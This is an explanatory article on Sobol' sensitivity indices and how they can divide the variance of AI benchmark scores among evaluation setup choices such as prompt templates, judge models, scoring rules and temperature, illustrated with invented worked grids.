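# Sobol' sensitivity indices and the sources of variance in AI benchmark scores

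## What a benchmark score depends on and what sensitivity analysis asks

Sobol' indices divide the variance of a computed result among its uncertain inputs. An index of 0.7 means that an input accounts for 70% of the variance. The indices are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol', who published them in 1990. They are part of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Engineers and environmental scientists use sensitivity analysis the most, mainly on simulations, such as those of water flowing through an aquifer.

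An AI benchmark score is also a computed result. An evaluator produces it by running test questions through a language model and a good deal of surrounding software, much of which another evaluator could have set up differently. It would be useful to know which of these setup choices change the score, and by how much.

### One score and the decisions behind it

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions with four possible answers each. It is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on it with different prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Anyone who reports a single number for a model on this or a similar benchmark has made at least the following decisions, or has inherited them from a software library:

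- The items, meaning the individual questions or tasks. Evaluators share the same 198 on GPQA-Diamond, but a fixed list can shrink in practice. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.
- The prompt template, which is the fixed wording around each question. Epoch AI compared four popular libraries and found four different templates for GPQA-Diamond. Two of them prescribe a last line of the form "Answer:" plus a letter. Two include a request to think step by step.
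- The examples in the prompt: how many solved questions the model reads before the real one, if any, and which.
- The temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The default is 0 in one of the four libraries, 0.5 in two and 1 in the last.
- The harness, which is the software around an agent that supplies its system prompt, tools and control loop (Epoch AI uses the word "scaffold"). GPQA-Diamond needs none. SWE-bench Verified does.
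- The judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, uses one.
- The scoring rule, the procedure that turns an answer or a judge's verdict into a number. On GPQA-Diamond this is usually a text pattern that picks the chosen letter out of the response. The rule must also cover requests that fail. When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, it retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. For the results on its public benchmarking page it normally makes sure that no errors remain.
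- The averaging. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and report the mean.

The evaluation pipeline is everything between the model and its reported score. A factor is an input to the pipeline that could have been set differently. The temperature is a parameter, meaning a numerical factor, and 0.6 is as legitimate a value for it as 0.5. Other factors are discrete, such as the choice of judge model or the choice among the four templates. The templates have no order and no intermediate values.

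A discrete factor is a structural choice when it changes the form of the computation. Replacing a text pattern with a judge is a structural choice because a second language model then helps produce the score. A configuration is one complete setting of all factors, and the full grid is the set of all combinations of options. The grid grows quickly, and four templates, three judges, two scoring rules and three temperatures already make 72 configurations.

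### The score as a function

With the model under test held fixed, the pipeline is a function:

Y = f(X_1, ..., X_k)

Here Y is the reported score, k is the number of factors and X_i is the setting of factor i. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) also describes a model as one output computed from a point in an n-dimensional box. The coordinates in that paper are all numbers, but many of an evaluator's factors have labels as settings. At temperatures above zero, two runs of the same configuration can give different scores, so the random seed counts as another factor unless the evaluator averages over enough runs to make its effect negligible.

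In their textbook *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) define an input as anything that can make the output vary. They point out that analysts therefore learn nothing about the importance of the inputs they keep fixed. For example, a study that uses one judge throughout cannot show that the choice of judge is harmless. Varying too many inputs, however, could make the score too uncertain to use. Saltelli and colleagues think this risk is smaller than it sounds, because in most analyses a few inputs create almost all the uncertainty. Their experience comes from simulation models, though, and evaluation pipelines may behave differently.

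To give Y a variance, the evaluator has to treat the settings as random by assigning each option a probability, called its weight. A configuration is then a random draw, which lets us define three quantities.

The mean, E(Y), is the average score over all configurations, weighted by their probabilities. The variance, Var(Y) = E[(Y − E(Y))²], is the average squared distance of the score from that mean. The conditional mean, E(Y | X_i = a), is the average score over only the configurations where factor i has option a, while the other factors still vary.

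In an invented example, template A prescribes a last line such as "Answer: C", and template B does not specify an answer format. The strict scoring rule accepts a letter only on a line in template A's format. The lenient rule accepts a clearly stated letter anywhere in the response.

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 78% | 78% |
| Template B | 60% | 78% |

The model's knowledge of science is the same in all four cells, but it scores 18 points lower in one of them because the strict rule discards correct answers that lack the expected line.

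With equal weights, the mean is 73.5 and the variance is 60.75 squared percentage points. The conditional mean is 78 for template A and 69 for template B. Each is 4.5 points from the overall mean, so the variance of the conditional mean is 4.5², or 20.25. The variance that remains once the template is fixed is 0 for template A, where both scores are 78, and 81 for template B, where they are 60 and 78. The average of these is 40.5, which added to 20.25 gives the total variance of 60.75.

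That sum is no accident of the numbers. It is an instance of the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | X_i)] + E[Var(Y | X_i)]

The first term measures how much the average score varies across the options for factor i. The second is the variance that remains, on average, once factor i is fixed. In the example, fixing the template would remove a third of the variance on average, so the template's first-order Sobol' index is one third. The law holds whenever Y has finite variance, whether X_i is a number or a label.

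### How much a score varies and what makes it vary

Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis both start from this set-up but answer different questions. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, sum up uncertainty analysis in the question "How uncertain is the prediction?" Sensitivity analysis concerns the relative importance of the inputs. For a benchmark score, uncertainty analysis estimates the spread, and sensitivity analysis divides that spread among the factors.

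Epoch AI's result for gpt-oss is of the first kind. From the range of 74% to 80%, a reader can judge roughly how far to trust a single score, but not whether the prompt or the temperature caused the variation. Possibly neither did. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about the same variation when it repeated the test with a single implementation. This is unsurprising with 198 questions. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, and the model gets about 77% of them right, a single run has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A sensitivity analysis might well attribute most of the variance to the random seed.

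Variance is only one way to summarise the spread of scores. An evaluator deciding whether a model passes a safety threshold may care more about the lowest 5% of scores than the typical distance from the mean. Saltelli and colleagues still recommend variance wherever the application allows it, because its statistical properties let an analyst trace it back to the factors. The range between the highest and lowest scores has no comparable decomposition.

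### Why changing one factor at a time fails

The most common form of sensitivity analysis is much simpler. The analyst picks a baseline in which every factor has its most likely value, changes one factor, records the difference in the output, and returns that factor to its baseline value before changing the next. Benchmark studies often do this too, for example by changing the prompt while keeping the model and settings the same.

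In the invented case above, each of the four possible baselines leads to a different finding. An analyst who starts from template A with the lenient rule sees the score stay at 78% after changing either the template or the scoring rule alone. The analyst concludes that neither factor matters, having never run the one configuration that scores 60%. Another analyst starts from that configuration, template B with the strict rule, and finds that each change raises the score by 18 points. Adding both gains to the 60% baseline predicts 96% for the two changes together, but the true score is 78%. An analyst who starts from template A with the strict rule would find that only the template matters, and one who starts from template B with the lenient rule would find that only the scoring rule matters.

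The cause is an interaction, which is the difference between the factors' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Changing one factor at a time works well when there are no interactions. Andrea Saltelli, the textbook's first author, explains the flaw for a general audience in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), where he says the method is sound only for a linear model. That condition suits numerical inputs, but linearity has no meaning for unordered options such as a list of templates. For those, the condition is additivity, meaning that each factor has the same effect whatever the settings of the others.

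Saltelli adds that with ten factors the method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric proof of this kind. If each of ten numerical factors runs from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Points that differ from the centre in a single coordinate all lie inside the ball that just touches the faces of the cube. This ball fills 0.25% of the cube in ten dimensions, compared with 79% in two. Coverage is also low when the factors are discrete. Ten factors with two options each have 1,024 configurations, of which the method tests 11. With three options each, it tests 21 of 59,049.

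Statisticians already know all this, but practice has been slow to follow. Saltelli put the share of sensitivity analyses with this flaw at 96% for 2014. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, searched the literature by keyword and found that global methods, which vary all inputs together over their whole range, made up about a fifth of roughly 16,500 documents. The main alternative is local sensitivity, the partial derivative of the output with respect to an input at one chosen point, which an evaluator cannot compute when the input is the choice of judge model.

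Epoch AI says that many details of a pipeline seem not to matter in isolation but add up across the whole pipeline. Small effects can add up without interacting. They can also hide an interaction, as in the table, and changing one detail at a time from a single baseline cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Where the indices came from

The oldest ancestor of Sobol' indices is the analysis of variance. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) credits Ronald Fisher and W. A. Mackenzie with introducing it in 1923 for quantities measured on a finite grid of factor settings, and the statistician Wassily Hoeffding with extending it in 1948 to functions of continuous variables.

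Hoeffding's decomposition of an arbitrary function is conventionally dated to 1948, which may be too early. His paper of that year, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, is about U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all ordered selections of a given number of observations from a sample. Fisher and van Zwet's memoir *Wassily Hoeffding* (2005) dates the decomposition to an unpublished paper of 1961. In 1969 Sobol' arrived at the same decomposition differently, by building the function up from simple step functions and then collecting the terms that belonged to each subset of variables.

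Chemists were the first to use such ideas for sensitivity analysis. In the early 1970s, R. I. Cukier and colleagues developed the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, which varies all inputs at once, each at its own frequency. An input that matters makes the output oscillate at that input's frequency, and the strength of the oscillation at that frequency and its multiples measures the input's share of the variance. Saltelli and colleagues note that the method was effective but hard to program, and for many years it gave only the effects of single inputs, not their interactions.

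Inspired by Cukier's work, Sobol' (1990) proved a general decomposition theorem in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* and proposed an algorithm for estimating the influence of any group of variables. Most authors cite the 1993 English translation. In 2001, Sobol' called the introduction of the indices "more or less evident" and regarded the algorithm as the real breakthrough. The algorithm estimates the indices by random sampling, using only values of the function, so anyone with the budget to run an evaluation pipeline can apply it, even though nobody can write down a formula for the pipeline.

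The indices of single factors can still be misleading. Sobol' gives the example of a model with the amounts of two chemical elements as inputs. Each amount may explain little of the variance by itself while the pair explains much of it, because the compounds that matter contain both elements. The total-effect index includes all the variance that involves a factor, alone or in any interaction. Toshimitsu Homma and Saltelli introduced it in these terms in 1996 and made it practical to compute, although Owen shows that Sobol' had already defined the same quantity for sets of variables.

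In traditional sensitivity analysis, the inputs are typically uncertain quantities, such as reaction rates and rainfall intensities, that an analyst can describe with probability distributions. An evaluator instead chooses a judge model from a list that someone drew up, and its effect on the score may depend on the template and scoring rule used with it. Are Sobol' indices still meaningful when the inputs are unordered choices that interact?

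## The variance decomposition and its two main indices

The decomposition behind Sobol' indices uses only conditional means and subtractions, so a factor does not have to be a number. An evaluator can average the scores obtained with one judge, just as an engineer can average the flows at one rainfall intensity.

Take an invented pipeline with three factors, a template t, a judge j and a scoring rule r, each with two options. If the two options are called +1 and −1, one line gives the score:

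Y = 70 + t + 4j + 2r + 3tj

The labels +1 and −1 imply no order and only keep the formula short. An evaluator would see just the eight scores:

| | j = +1, r = +1 | j = +1, r = −1 | j = −1, r = +1 | j = −1, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = +1 | 80 | 76 | 66 | 62 |
| t = −1 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 66 |

### From the grand mean to the interactions

The first term is the grand mean, the average of all configurations. With equal weights it is 70.

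Each factor's term is its conditional mean minus the grand mean. The four scores with t = +1 average 71 and the four with t = −1 average 69, so the template's term is +1 or −1. The judge's conditional means are 74 and 66, so its term is +4 or −4. The scoring rule's conditional means are 72 and 68, so its term is +2 or −2.

A pairwise term is the part of the average score for a pair of settings that the overall mean and the single terms don't account for. For t = +1 and j = +1, the mean and single terms add up to 70 + 1 + 4 = 75, but the two scores with these settings are 80 and 76, which average 78. The pairwise term for this template and judge is therefore +3. It is also +3 when both are −1, and −3 for the two mixed combinations. The pairwise terms for template and rule, and for judge and rule, are all zero. The three-way term, found by subtracting all the earlier terms from each individual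 score, is also zero everywhere.

In general notation, the terms are:

f_0 = E(Y)

f_i = E(Y | X_i) − f_0

f_ij = E(Y | X_i, X_j) − f_i − f_j − f_0

The pattern continues up to a single term for all k factors together. Each subset of the factors has one term, which makes 2^k terms including the constant. The terms always add up to Y because the last one equals Y minus all the others.

### Why the variances add

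These terms are useful because they are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Adding up to Y is not enough to make them useful, since any collection of terms does so once a remainder is included.

The variance decomposition requires that the factors be independent and that the output have a finite mean square. A score between 0 and 100 always meets the second condition. Owen and Hoyt (2021), in *Efficient Estimation of the ANOVA Mean Dimension*, state both conditions for inputs from general domains, not just numeric ones. They also assume that the variance is above zero, since otherwise there is nothing to divide.

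Independence means that the option drawn for one factor gives no information about the options drawn for the others. It comes in when we show that a term averages to zero over any one of its own factors. Take the pairwise term for template and judge, keep the template fixed, and average over the judges:

- E(Y | t, j) averages to E(Y | t).
- f_j averages to zero, provided that the judges occur in the same proportions with this template as they do overall.
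- What remains is E(Y | t) − f_t − f_0, which is zero by the definition of f_t.

The middle step requires the inputs to be independent. If one template ran mostly with the lenient judge, f_j would average above zero for that template, and the judge's leniency would count toward the template's effect.

Now multiply any two different terms. At least one factor belongs to one of them and not to the other. Averaging the product over that factor leaves the other term unchanged and turns the first into zero, so the covariance is zero. Owen proves the general case by induction on the number of factors in a term. The result is

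V(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + ... + V_12...k

where each V is the variance of the term with the same subscript. In the grid, the template contributes 1, the judge 16, the rule 4 and the template-judge interaction 9. These add up to 30, which is also the variance of the eight scores when we calculate it directly.

Factors can be independent and still interact, because independence depends on how the evaluator draws the configurations, while interaction depends on what the pipeline does with them. In the grid, the template and the judge are independent because each template is paired with each judge equally often, but they interact strongly. Running the full grid with equal weights makes the factors independent. Without independence, the indices lose their usual meaning, and a factor's total-effect index can even be smaller than its first-order index, as mogp-emulator's *Discussion* shows for two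 correlated inputs.

The decomposition works the same way for factors with more than two options. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, works through a made-up table of potato yields with three fertiliser levels and four varieties, which, like judge models, have no natural order. The average yield is 123 kg. The third fertiliser level adds 19.4 and the third variety subtracts 17.6, so without an interaction the two together would yield 124.8. The actual value in the table is 111.9, so the interaction is −12.9. When the terms are squared and averaged over the whole table, the fertiliser accounts for 48% of the variance, the variety for 32% and their interaction for 20%.

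### The first-order index and the total-effect index

The first-order index of a factor is the variance of its own term as a share of the total:

S_i = V(E[Y | X_i]) / V(Y)

In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) note that the first-order index equals the squared correlation ratio, η², which Karl Pearson introduced in the early 1900s and many analyses of variance still report.

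The total-effect index comes from fixing everything else:

S_Ti = E[V(Y | X_~i)] / V(Y)

X_~i stands for all the factors except X_i. To calculate the template's index, we pair the configurations that differ only in the template, which are the columns of the table: 80 and 72, 76 and 68, 66 and 70, 62 and 66. The variances within the pairs are 16, 16, 4 and 4, which average 10. Dividing this by 30, the variance of all eight scores, gives 0.33.

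This number is the sum of all the terms that involve the template, because the other terms are constant when the judge and the rule are fixed and so contribute no variance. The law of total variance gives the same answer by subtracting what the judge and the rule together explain from the total. They explain 16 + 4 = 20 of the 30 units, and the remaining 10 are the template's own 1 plus the 9 it shares with the judge.

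| Factor | S_i | S_Ti | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Judge | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Scoring rule | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 0.70 | 1.30 | |

The first-order indices add up to at most 1, because they leave out the interactions, whose shares of the total variance can't be negative. The total-effect indices add up to at least 1, because they count each interaction once for every factor in it. In the grid, the full 0.30 from the interaction between judge and template counts toward both factors' total-effect indices. Both sums equal 1 only if the pipeline is additive.

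The sum of the total-effect indices is called the mean dimension. It lies between 1 and the number of factors, and it is the average number of factors per term, weighted by each term's variance. For the grid it is 1.3. Owen and Hoyt estimated it for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and found values between 1.35 and 2.0 for the inputs to its final layer, so the network used the pixels mostly one, two or three at a time. Whether evaluation pipelines are equally simple has to be measured.

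With ten factors there are 1,023 terms besides the constant, too many to look at. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend reporting only the two indices for each factor, which makes 20 numbers. But as Lo Piano and colleagues point out, a gap between S_i and S_Ti shows that a factor interacts with others without showing which ones. In the grid, we can guess that the two factors with gaps interact with each other, but if four factors had gaps, we couldn't tell which interacted with which.

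The numerator of S_i, V(E[Y | X_i]), is the variance in the output when X_i varies and the output is averaged over all other factors. It is commonly misread as the variance when X_i varies and all other factors stay at nominal values, which is what the one-at-a-time method measures. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online guide, describes it this way. In the example, the numerator for the template is 1, because the template's effect is averaged over both judges. Varying the template with the judge fixed produces a variance of 16 at +1 and 4 at −1.

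### Indices for groups of factors

Evaluators often choose several options at once, for example by adopting a software library that includes both a template and a scoring rule. The variance decomposition also applies to such groups of factors. The closed index of a group is the sum of all terms whose factors all belong to the group. It equals the variance of the conditional mean of Y given the group, divided by V(Y). The total index of a group is the sum of all terms that involve at least one of its factors.

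Taken as a group, the template and the rule have a closed index of (1 + 4)/30 = 0.17. Their total index is 0.47 because it also includes the template's interaction with the judge. The closed index of a group and the total index of all the remaining factors always sum to 1. Here the only remaining factor is the judge, whose total index is 0.83.

Group indices can also isolate an interaction. The closed index of template and judge is 26/30, or 0.87. Subtracting their first-order indices leaves 0.30, the pairwise term's share of the variance. The terminology varies. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) bases the Sobol index of a set of factors on the variance of that set's own term alone, which would give 0.30 for template and judge. Owen's "lower Sobol' index" of the same set is the closed index, 0.87. The two definitions agree for a single factor.

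Saltelli and colleagues give a more extreme example, which resembles a composite indicator for ranking countries. It sums four variables from statistical offices, each multiplied by a weight that experts supply. As a group, the variables explain 20% of the variance. The weights alone explain none, because each multiplies a variable that averages zero, so changing a weight does not change the average result. The other 80% comes from interactions between weights and variables. An analyst with only the first-order indices would conclude that the experts' opinions had no influence.

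### Which factor to settle first

An evaluator who wants scores to vary less might have time to settle only one factor. Saltelli and colleagues call the problem of choosing it factor prioritisation. They suppose that every factor has a true value, that each true value takes the same effort to find, and that the analyst wants to start with the factor that will reduce the variance most. Nobody knows the true values in advance, so the best guide is the average reduction, which S_i measures.

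A choice of judge has no true value in this sense. Evaluators can still settle it, by agreeing on a standard or by checking the candidates against human graders, and the arithmetic is the same. The grid has a variance of 30 before anyone settles anything. Afterwards it has:

| Factor settled | Variance left at +1 | Variance left at −1 | Average left | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 53 | 5 | 29 | 1 |
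| Judge | 20 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Scoring rule | 26 | 26 | 26 | 4 |

Dividing the last column by 30 gives the three first-order indices. The judge's is clearly the largest, so the judge is the best factor to fix on average. Saltelli and colleagues still call the choice a gamble, because fixing a factor can increase the variance in a particular case, though never on average. In the first row, fixing the template at +1 raises the variance from 30 to 53, because it keeps exactly those configurations in which the two judges are 14 points apart. Fixing it at −1 lowers the variance to 5, which is less than fixing the judge leaves at either value.

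Evaluators have an advantage over the analyst in the textbook because they can often choose the option themselves and look up the variance it leaves. Choosing on low variance alone would be a mistake, because the two judges nearly agree when t = −1 but could both be wrong.

S_i ranks factors by how much variance settling each one alone would remove on average, so the two highest-ranked factors may not be the best pair to settle. Here the judge and the rule have the highest first-order indices, and settling both leaves an average variance of 10. Settling the judge and the template leaves an average of 4, even though the template has the lowest first-order index of the three, because most of the variance remaining after the judge is settled comes from the template. Saltelli and colleagues describe a related task, variance cutting, in which the analyst tries to bring the variance below a given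 tolerance by settling as few factors as possible. The relevant indices for that task are the closed indices of pairs and larger groups.

### Which factor can be fixed without loss

The opposite task, called factor fixing, is to find factors that an evaluator can stop varying to save runs or simplify a report. It requires the total-effect index.

The total-effect index S_Ti is an average of variances, which cannot be negative. If the average is zero, every one of those variances must be zero, so changing factor i never changes the score, whatever the settings of the other factors. Conversely, a factor that never changes the score has a total-effect index of zero. A zero index is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a factor to have no effect on the score, but only for the options on the evaluator's list and the weights given to them.

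A first-order index of zero is necessary but not sufficient for a factor to have no influence, because opposite effects can cancel. In the grid, the template's effects partly cancel. Changing it from −1 to +1 raises the score by 8 points with one judge and lowers it by 4 with the other, so the average effect is 2 points and S_i is only 0.03.

Suppose two evaluators see the template's first-order index of 0.03 and decide to ignore the template. One runs everything with t = +1 and finds that the judge accounts for 49 of the 53 units of variance, or 92%. The other uses t = −1 and finds that the judge accounts for 1 unit out of 5, and the scoring rule for the other 4. They would disagree about which factor matters most because they fixed the template at different values. The template's total-effect index of 0.33, which includes its interactions with other factors, shows that they should not have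 ignored it.

The scoring rule, by contrast, has equal first-order and total indices, so it has no interactions. Fixing it moves every score by the same 2 points and doesn't change the effects of the template or the judge. But its index of 0.13 means that it accounts for 13% of the variance in scores, and an evaluator who fixes the rule hides that variation.

IMMM-SFA suggests setting a cutoff for the total-effect index, below which a factor counts as non-influential. Because the index is a share of the total variance, a cutoff can mislead when that variance is large. Owen notes that the indices have no units, and that anyone who needs an answer in metres or volts has to go back to the numerator. For a benchmark scored in points, if the total variance is 100, even a total-effect index of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which could be more than the difference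 between two models.

Owen also interprets the total index as the most damage an adversary could do by controlling the factor. In benchmarking, the adversary could be a developer who picks the template after seeing which one gives the model the highest score. This interpretation holds when damage is measured in units of variance and averaged over the other factors. The developer's gain in points would depend on the judge, at 8 with one and 4 with the other.

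### What variance leaves out

Squaring removes the direction of an effect. The judge's first-order index would still be 0.53 if the two judges' conditional means were swapped, so readers cannot tell from the index which judge is lenient. A report can easily fix this by printing the conditional means, here 74 and 66, next to the indices.

A few extreme scores can also dominate a variance. If a software fault turned the 62 in the grid into a 0, the variance would rise from 30 to 574 and the total-effect index of the scoring rule would rise from 0.13 to 0.48. These values would be correct, but they would mostly reflect one broken run. IMMM-SFA reports concerns that heavy tails, outliers and output distributions with several peaks can all distort variance-based indices.

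Worst cases need separate treatment. Suppose that a model must score at least 65 to pass. Only one of the eight configurations fails, with a score of 62, and changing any one of its three options would raise the score to at least 66. The three factors therefore matter equally for failure, although their total-effect indices are 0.33, 0.83 and 0.13. Saltelli and colleagues treat identifying the factors that lead to failure as a third kind of task, factor mapping, and do not recommend variance for it. Instead, the analyst runs many configurations, separates acceptable from unacceptable results, and checks whether each factor's settings are distributed differently in the two sets. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) covers another option for the tails, an index built around a chosen quantile.

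The most general reply to these problems is a moment-independent measure, which compares whole distributions instead of variances. The best known is Emanuele Borgonovo's δ:

δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | X_i)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the probability density of the score when everything varies, and p(y | X_i) is its density when factor i is fixed. The integral measures how much the two densities differ, and the expectation averages this difference over the factor's options. If fixing the factor never changes the distribution, δ is 0.

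In *What about totals?*, Plischke and Borgonovo tested the sensitivity measure δ on a standard function whose third input affects the output only through an interaction. That input had a first-order index close to 0 and a total-effect index of about 0.25. Its δ was 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a dummy input with no effect, so δ detected an influence that the first-order index missed. δ can also be estimated from existing runs, whereas the usual way to estimate a total-effect index requires specially arranged runs.

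Plischke and Borgonovo propose δ as an alternative basis for factor fixing, but it is less safe than the total-effect index because it can be 0 for a factor that affects the scores. Suppose Y = 70 + 3tj, where the template t and a second factor j are independent and each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. With either template, half of the scores are 73 and half are 67. Fixing the template therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, and the template's δ is 0. But changing the template moves every score by 6 points, and its total-effect index is 1.

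On a small grid, δ also has the problem that it ignores how far apart the scores are. If the 62 became a 0, δ would stay the same for all three factors, which is helpful if the 0 is a software fault but not if it is a genuine collapse. If all eight scores were different, δ would be 0.5 for every factor, however small its effect. Evaluators would need enough repeated runs to estimate smooth distributions before they could use δ to tell an important factor from a trivial one. Unlike the variances of the terms, the δ values do not divide a total among the factors.

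## Separating a choice of structure from the parameters inside it

Some scoring rules have adjustable settings. An exact-match rule has none, because it counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Under a graded rule, a judge rates each answer, and the answer passes if its rating reaches an adjustable threshold. When an evaluator is unsure about both the rule and the threshold, the rule is a structural choice, and the threshold is a parameter that exists only if the graded rule is chosen.

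### The trigger variable

A structural choice enters the variance decomposition through a trigger variable, a random variable whose value selects the option for each run. Torii, Begnini and Kroetz (2022), in *Mechanical model comparison using Sobol' indices*, define one for m competing models of the same quantity:

Y = f_w(X) when W = w, with probability 1/m for each w from 1 to m

The trigger W is then a factor like any other. Its first-order index S_W depends on how far apart the options' average scores are. Its total-effect index S_TW also includes differences between options that occur at particular parameter settings but cancel out when averaged over all settings.

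Suppose an evaluator chooses between exact match and the graded rule with equal probability. Exact match gives a score of 60. The graded rule gives 64 + 6u, where u represents the pass threshold and is uniform between −1 and 1, so the score ranges from 58 at the strictest threshold to 70 at the most lenient. The evaluator draws u in every run, even with exact match, where it has no effect. This keeps u independent of the choice of rule, W, as the decomposition requires.

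The two rules have average scores of 60 and 64, each 2 points from the overall mean of 62, so the rule alone contributes a variance of 4. The variance within a rule is 0 for exact match and 12 for the graded rule, an average of 6, so the total variance is 10. Averaged over both rules, the score at a given threshold is 62 + 3u, so the threshold alone contributes 3. The remaining 3 comes from the interaction between the rule and the threshold.

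| Factor | Alone | Interaction | S_i | S_Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Threshold | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The choice of rule and the threshold necessarily interact, because moving the threshold changes the score under only one of the two rules. Any parameter that affects the score under one option but doesn't exist under another interacts with the choice of option in the same way.

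### Why there is no single split

The split of this variance between structure and parameters depends on which we settle first. If we settle the rule first, we remove 4 of the 10 units on average, and the remaining 6 all come from the threshold. That suggests 40% for structure and 60% for parameters. If we settle the threshold first, we remove 3 units on average and leave 7 for the rule, which suggests 70% for structure and 30% for parameters. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the 3 units of interaction belong to the rule and the threshold jointly, and each calculation assigns them to whichever factor is settled second. An evaluator who reports only "40% structure, 60% parameters" has assigned the interaction to the parameters without saying so.

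In an analysis of the graded rule alone, the threshold explains 100% of the variance because nothing else varies. An analysis of exact match alone has no variance to explain.

The trigger's indices also depend on the range of the parameters. If the evaluator considered only thresholds half as far from the middle, the graded score would be 64 + 3u and the total variance would be 5.5. The rule alone would still contribute 4 to the variance, but S_W would rise from 0.4 to 0.73.

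Torii and colleagues show the same dependence with a quadratic function of two inputs and its straight-line approximation around the point (6, 6). The trigger's total-effect index was about 0.3% when the inputs were centred on that point with standard deviations of 1, and 29% when the inputs were centred on 9 and 10. Widening the standard deviations to 2 and 3 reduced the index to 13%, because the inputs then caused more variance of their own. Torii and colleagues interpret this fall as greater similarity between the two functions, but the average gap between the functions grew from 39 to 50. Their second example compares two ways of calculating the bending strength of a concrete beam, and there the index ranges from 2% to 82% depending on the steel content and the strength of the concrete. A trigger's index therefore shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of the options.

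Adding a structural choice to a model can lower the total variance of its result if some of the options produce less spread. Saltelli and Lachi (2025) show this in *Modelling of the Modelling Process for Sustainable Development*, using a toy version of the Human Development Index with three components. The variance was 0.019 when they added the components and 0.038 when they multiplied them. It rose to 0.072 when they introduced a trigger that chose among eight mixtures of adding and multiplying, and this trigger accounted for most of the variance. When they added a second trigger, which switched the components between a uniform and a normal distribution, the variance fell to 0.052 because the normal distribution is more concentrated.

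### Methods from environmental modelling

Hydrologists had to deal with this problem early because they have several accepted formulas for processes such as infiltration and snowmelt, each with its own parameters. *Process interactions can change process ranking in a coupled complex system* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) traces the first explicit treatment of model choice within Sobol's framework to work that Tarantola led in 2002.

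*A General Probabilistic Framework for uncertainty and global sensitivity analysis* (Baroni and Tarantola, 2014) developed that work into a method for almost any kind of input. For each source of uncertainty, the analyst prepares a list of complete versions, such as 128 sets of soil parameters or 128 weather records, and numbers them. The Sobol' algorithm then draws the numbers. Later authors call this the discrete value method. Baroni and Tarantola applied it to a model of water, solutes and heat moving through soil, with five sources of uncertainty: model structure (how finely the model divided the soil into layers), weather data, crop parameters, soil properties and measurement error.

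The method suits evaluation pipelines because an evaluator can number judges or templates as easily as weather records. It gives one pair of indices for each list but none for the individual parameters inside a list. It also goes wrong when two lists contain the same parameter. For example, an evaluator might list complete prompt set-ups and complete judge set-ups that each include a value for the same token limit. A run that combines entry 5 of one list with entry 12 of the other then has two values for that limit, and the evaluator has to overwrite one.

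Dai, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *A new process sensitivity index to identify important system processes*, put the choice of formula and the parameters of every formula into one group. In the notation used so far, their index for a process K is

PS_K = V(E[Y | M_K, θ_K]) / V(Y)

where M_K is the formula chosen for the process and θ_K stands for that formula's parameters. This is the closed index of the group. Suppose that the invented pipeline also has a template that raises or lowers every score by 2 points. The total variance becomes 14, of which scoring accounts for 10, or 71%, and the template for 4, or 29%. Nobody has to decide how to divide the interaction between rule and threshold, because both are in the scoring group. On the other hand, the index gives no guidance on whether to settle the rule or the threshold.

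Dai and colleagues tested their index on a synthetic groundwater model with two formulas for recharge and two for geology. Yang and colleagues added two formulas for snowmelt, making eight complete models. One of their geology formulas has a single hydraulic conductivity for the whole aquifer, while the other has separate values for two zones, so here too some parameters exist under only one option. Yang and colleagues also introduced a total-effect version of the index, which ranked the three processes differently from the original because the processes interact.

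Yang and colleagues explain that analysing each complete model separately and averaging the results fails because the average leaves out the variance between models. In the scoring example, the threshold's index is 1 under the graded rule and undefined under exact match. Even if we count the undefined value as 0, the average is 0.5, which is neither the first-order index of 0.3 nor the total-effect index of 0.6.

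### Four questions and 108 watershed models

The most detailed of these methods comes from Mai, Craig and Tolson (2020), in *Simultaneously determining global sensitivities of model parameters and model structure*. Their *Corrigendum* (2020), published ten days later, corrects the data statement, acknowledgements and reference list and leaves the results as they were. The paper distinguishes four questions:

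- Which parameter matters most within one given model?
- Which parameter matters most across all the model structures?
- Which option for a process matters most, when all the parameters of that option vary together?
- Which process matters most, when its choice of option and all its parameters vary together?

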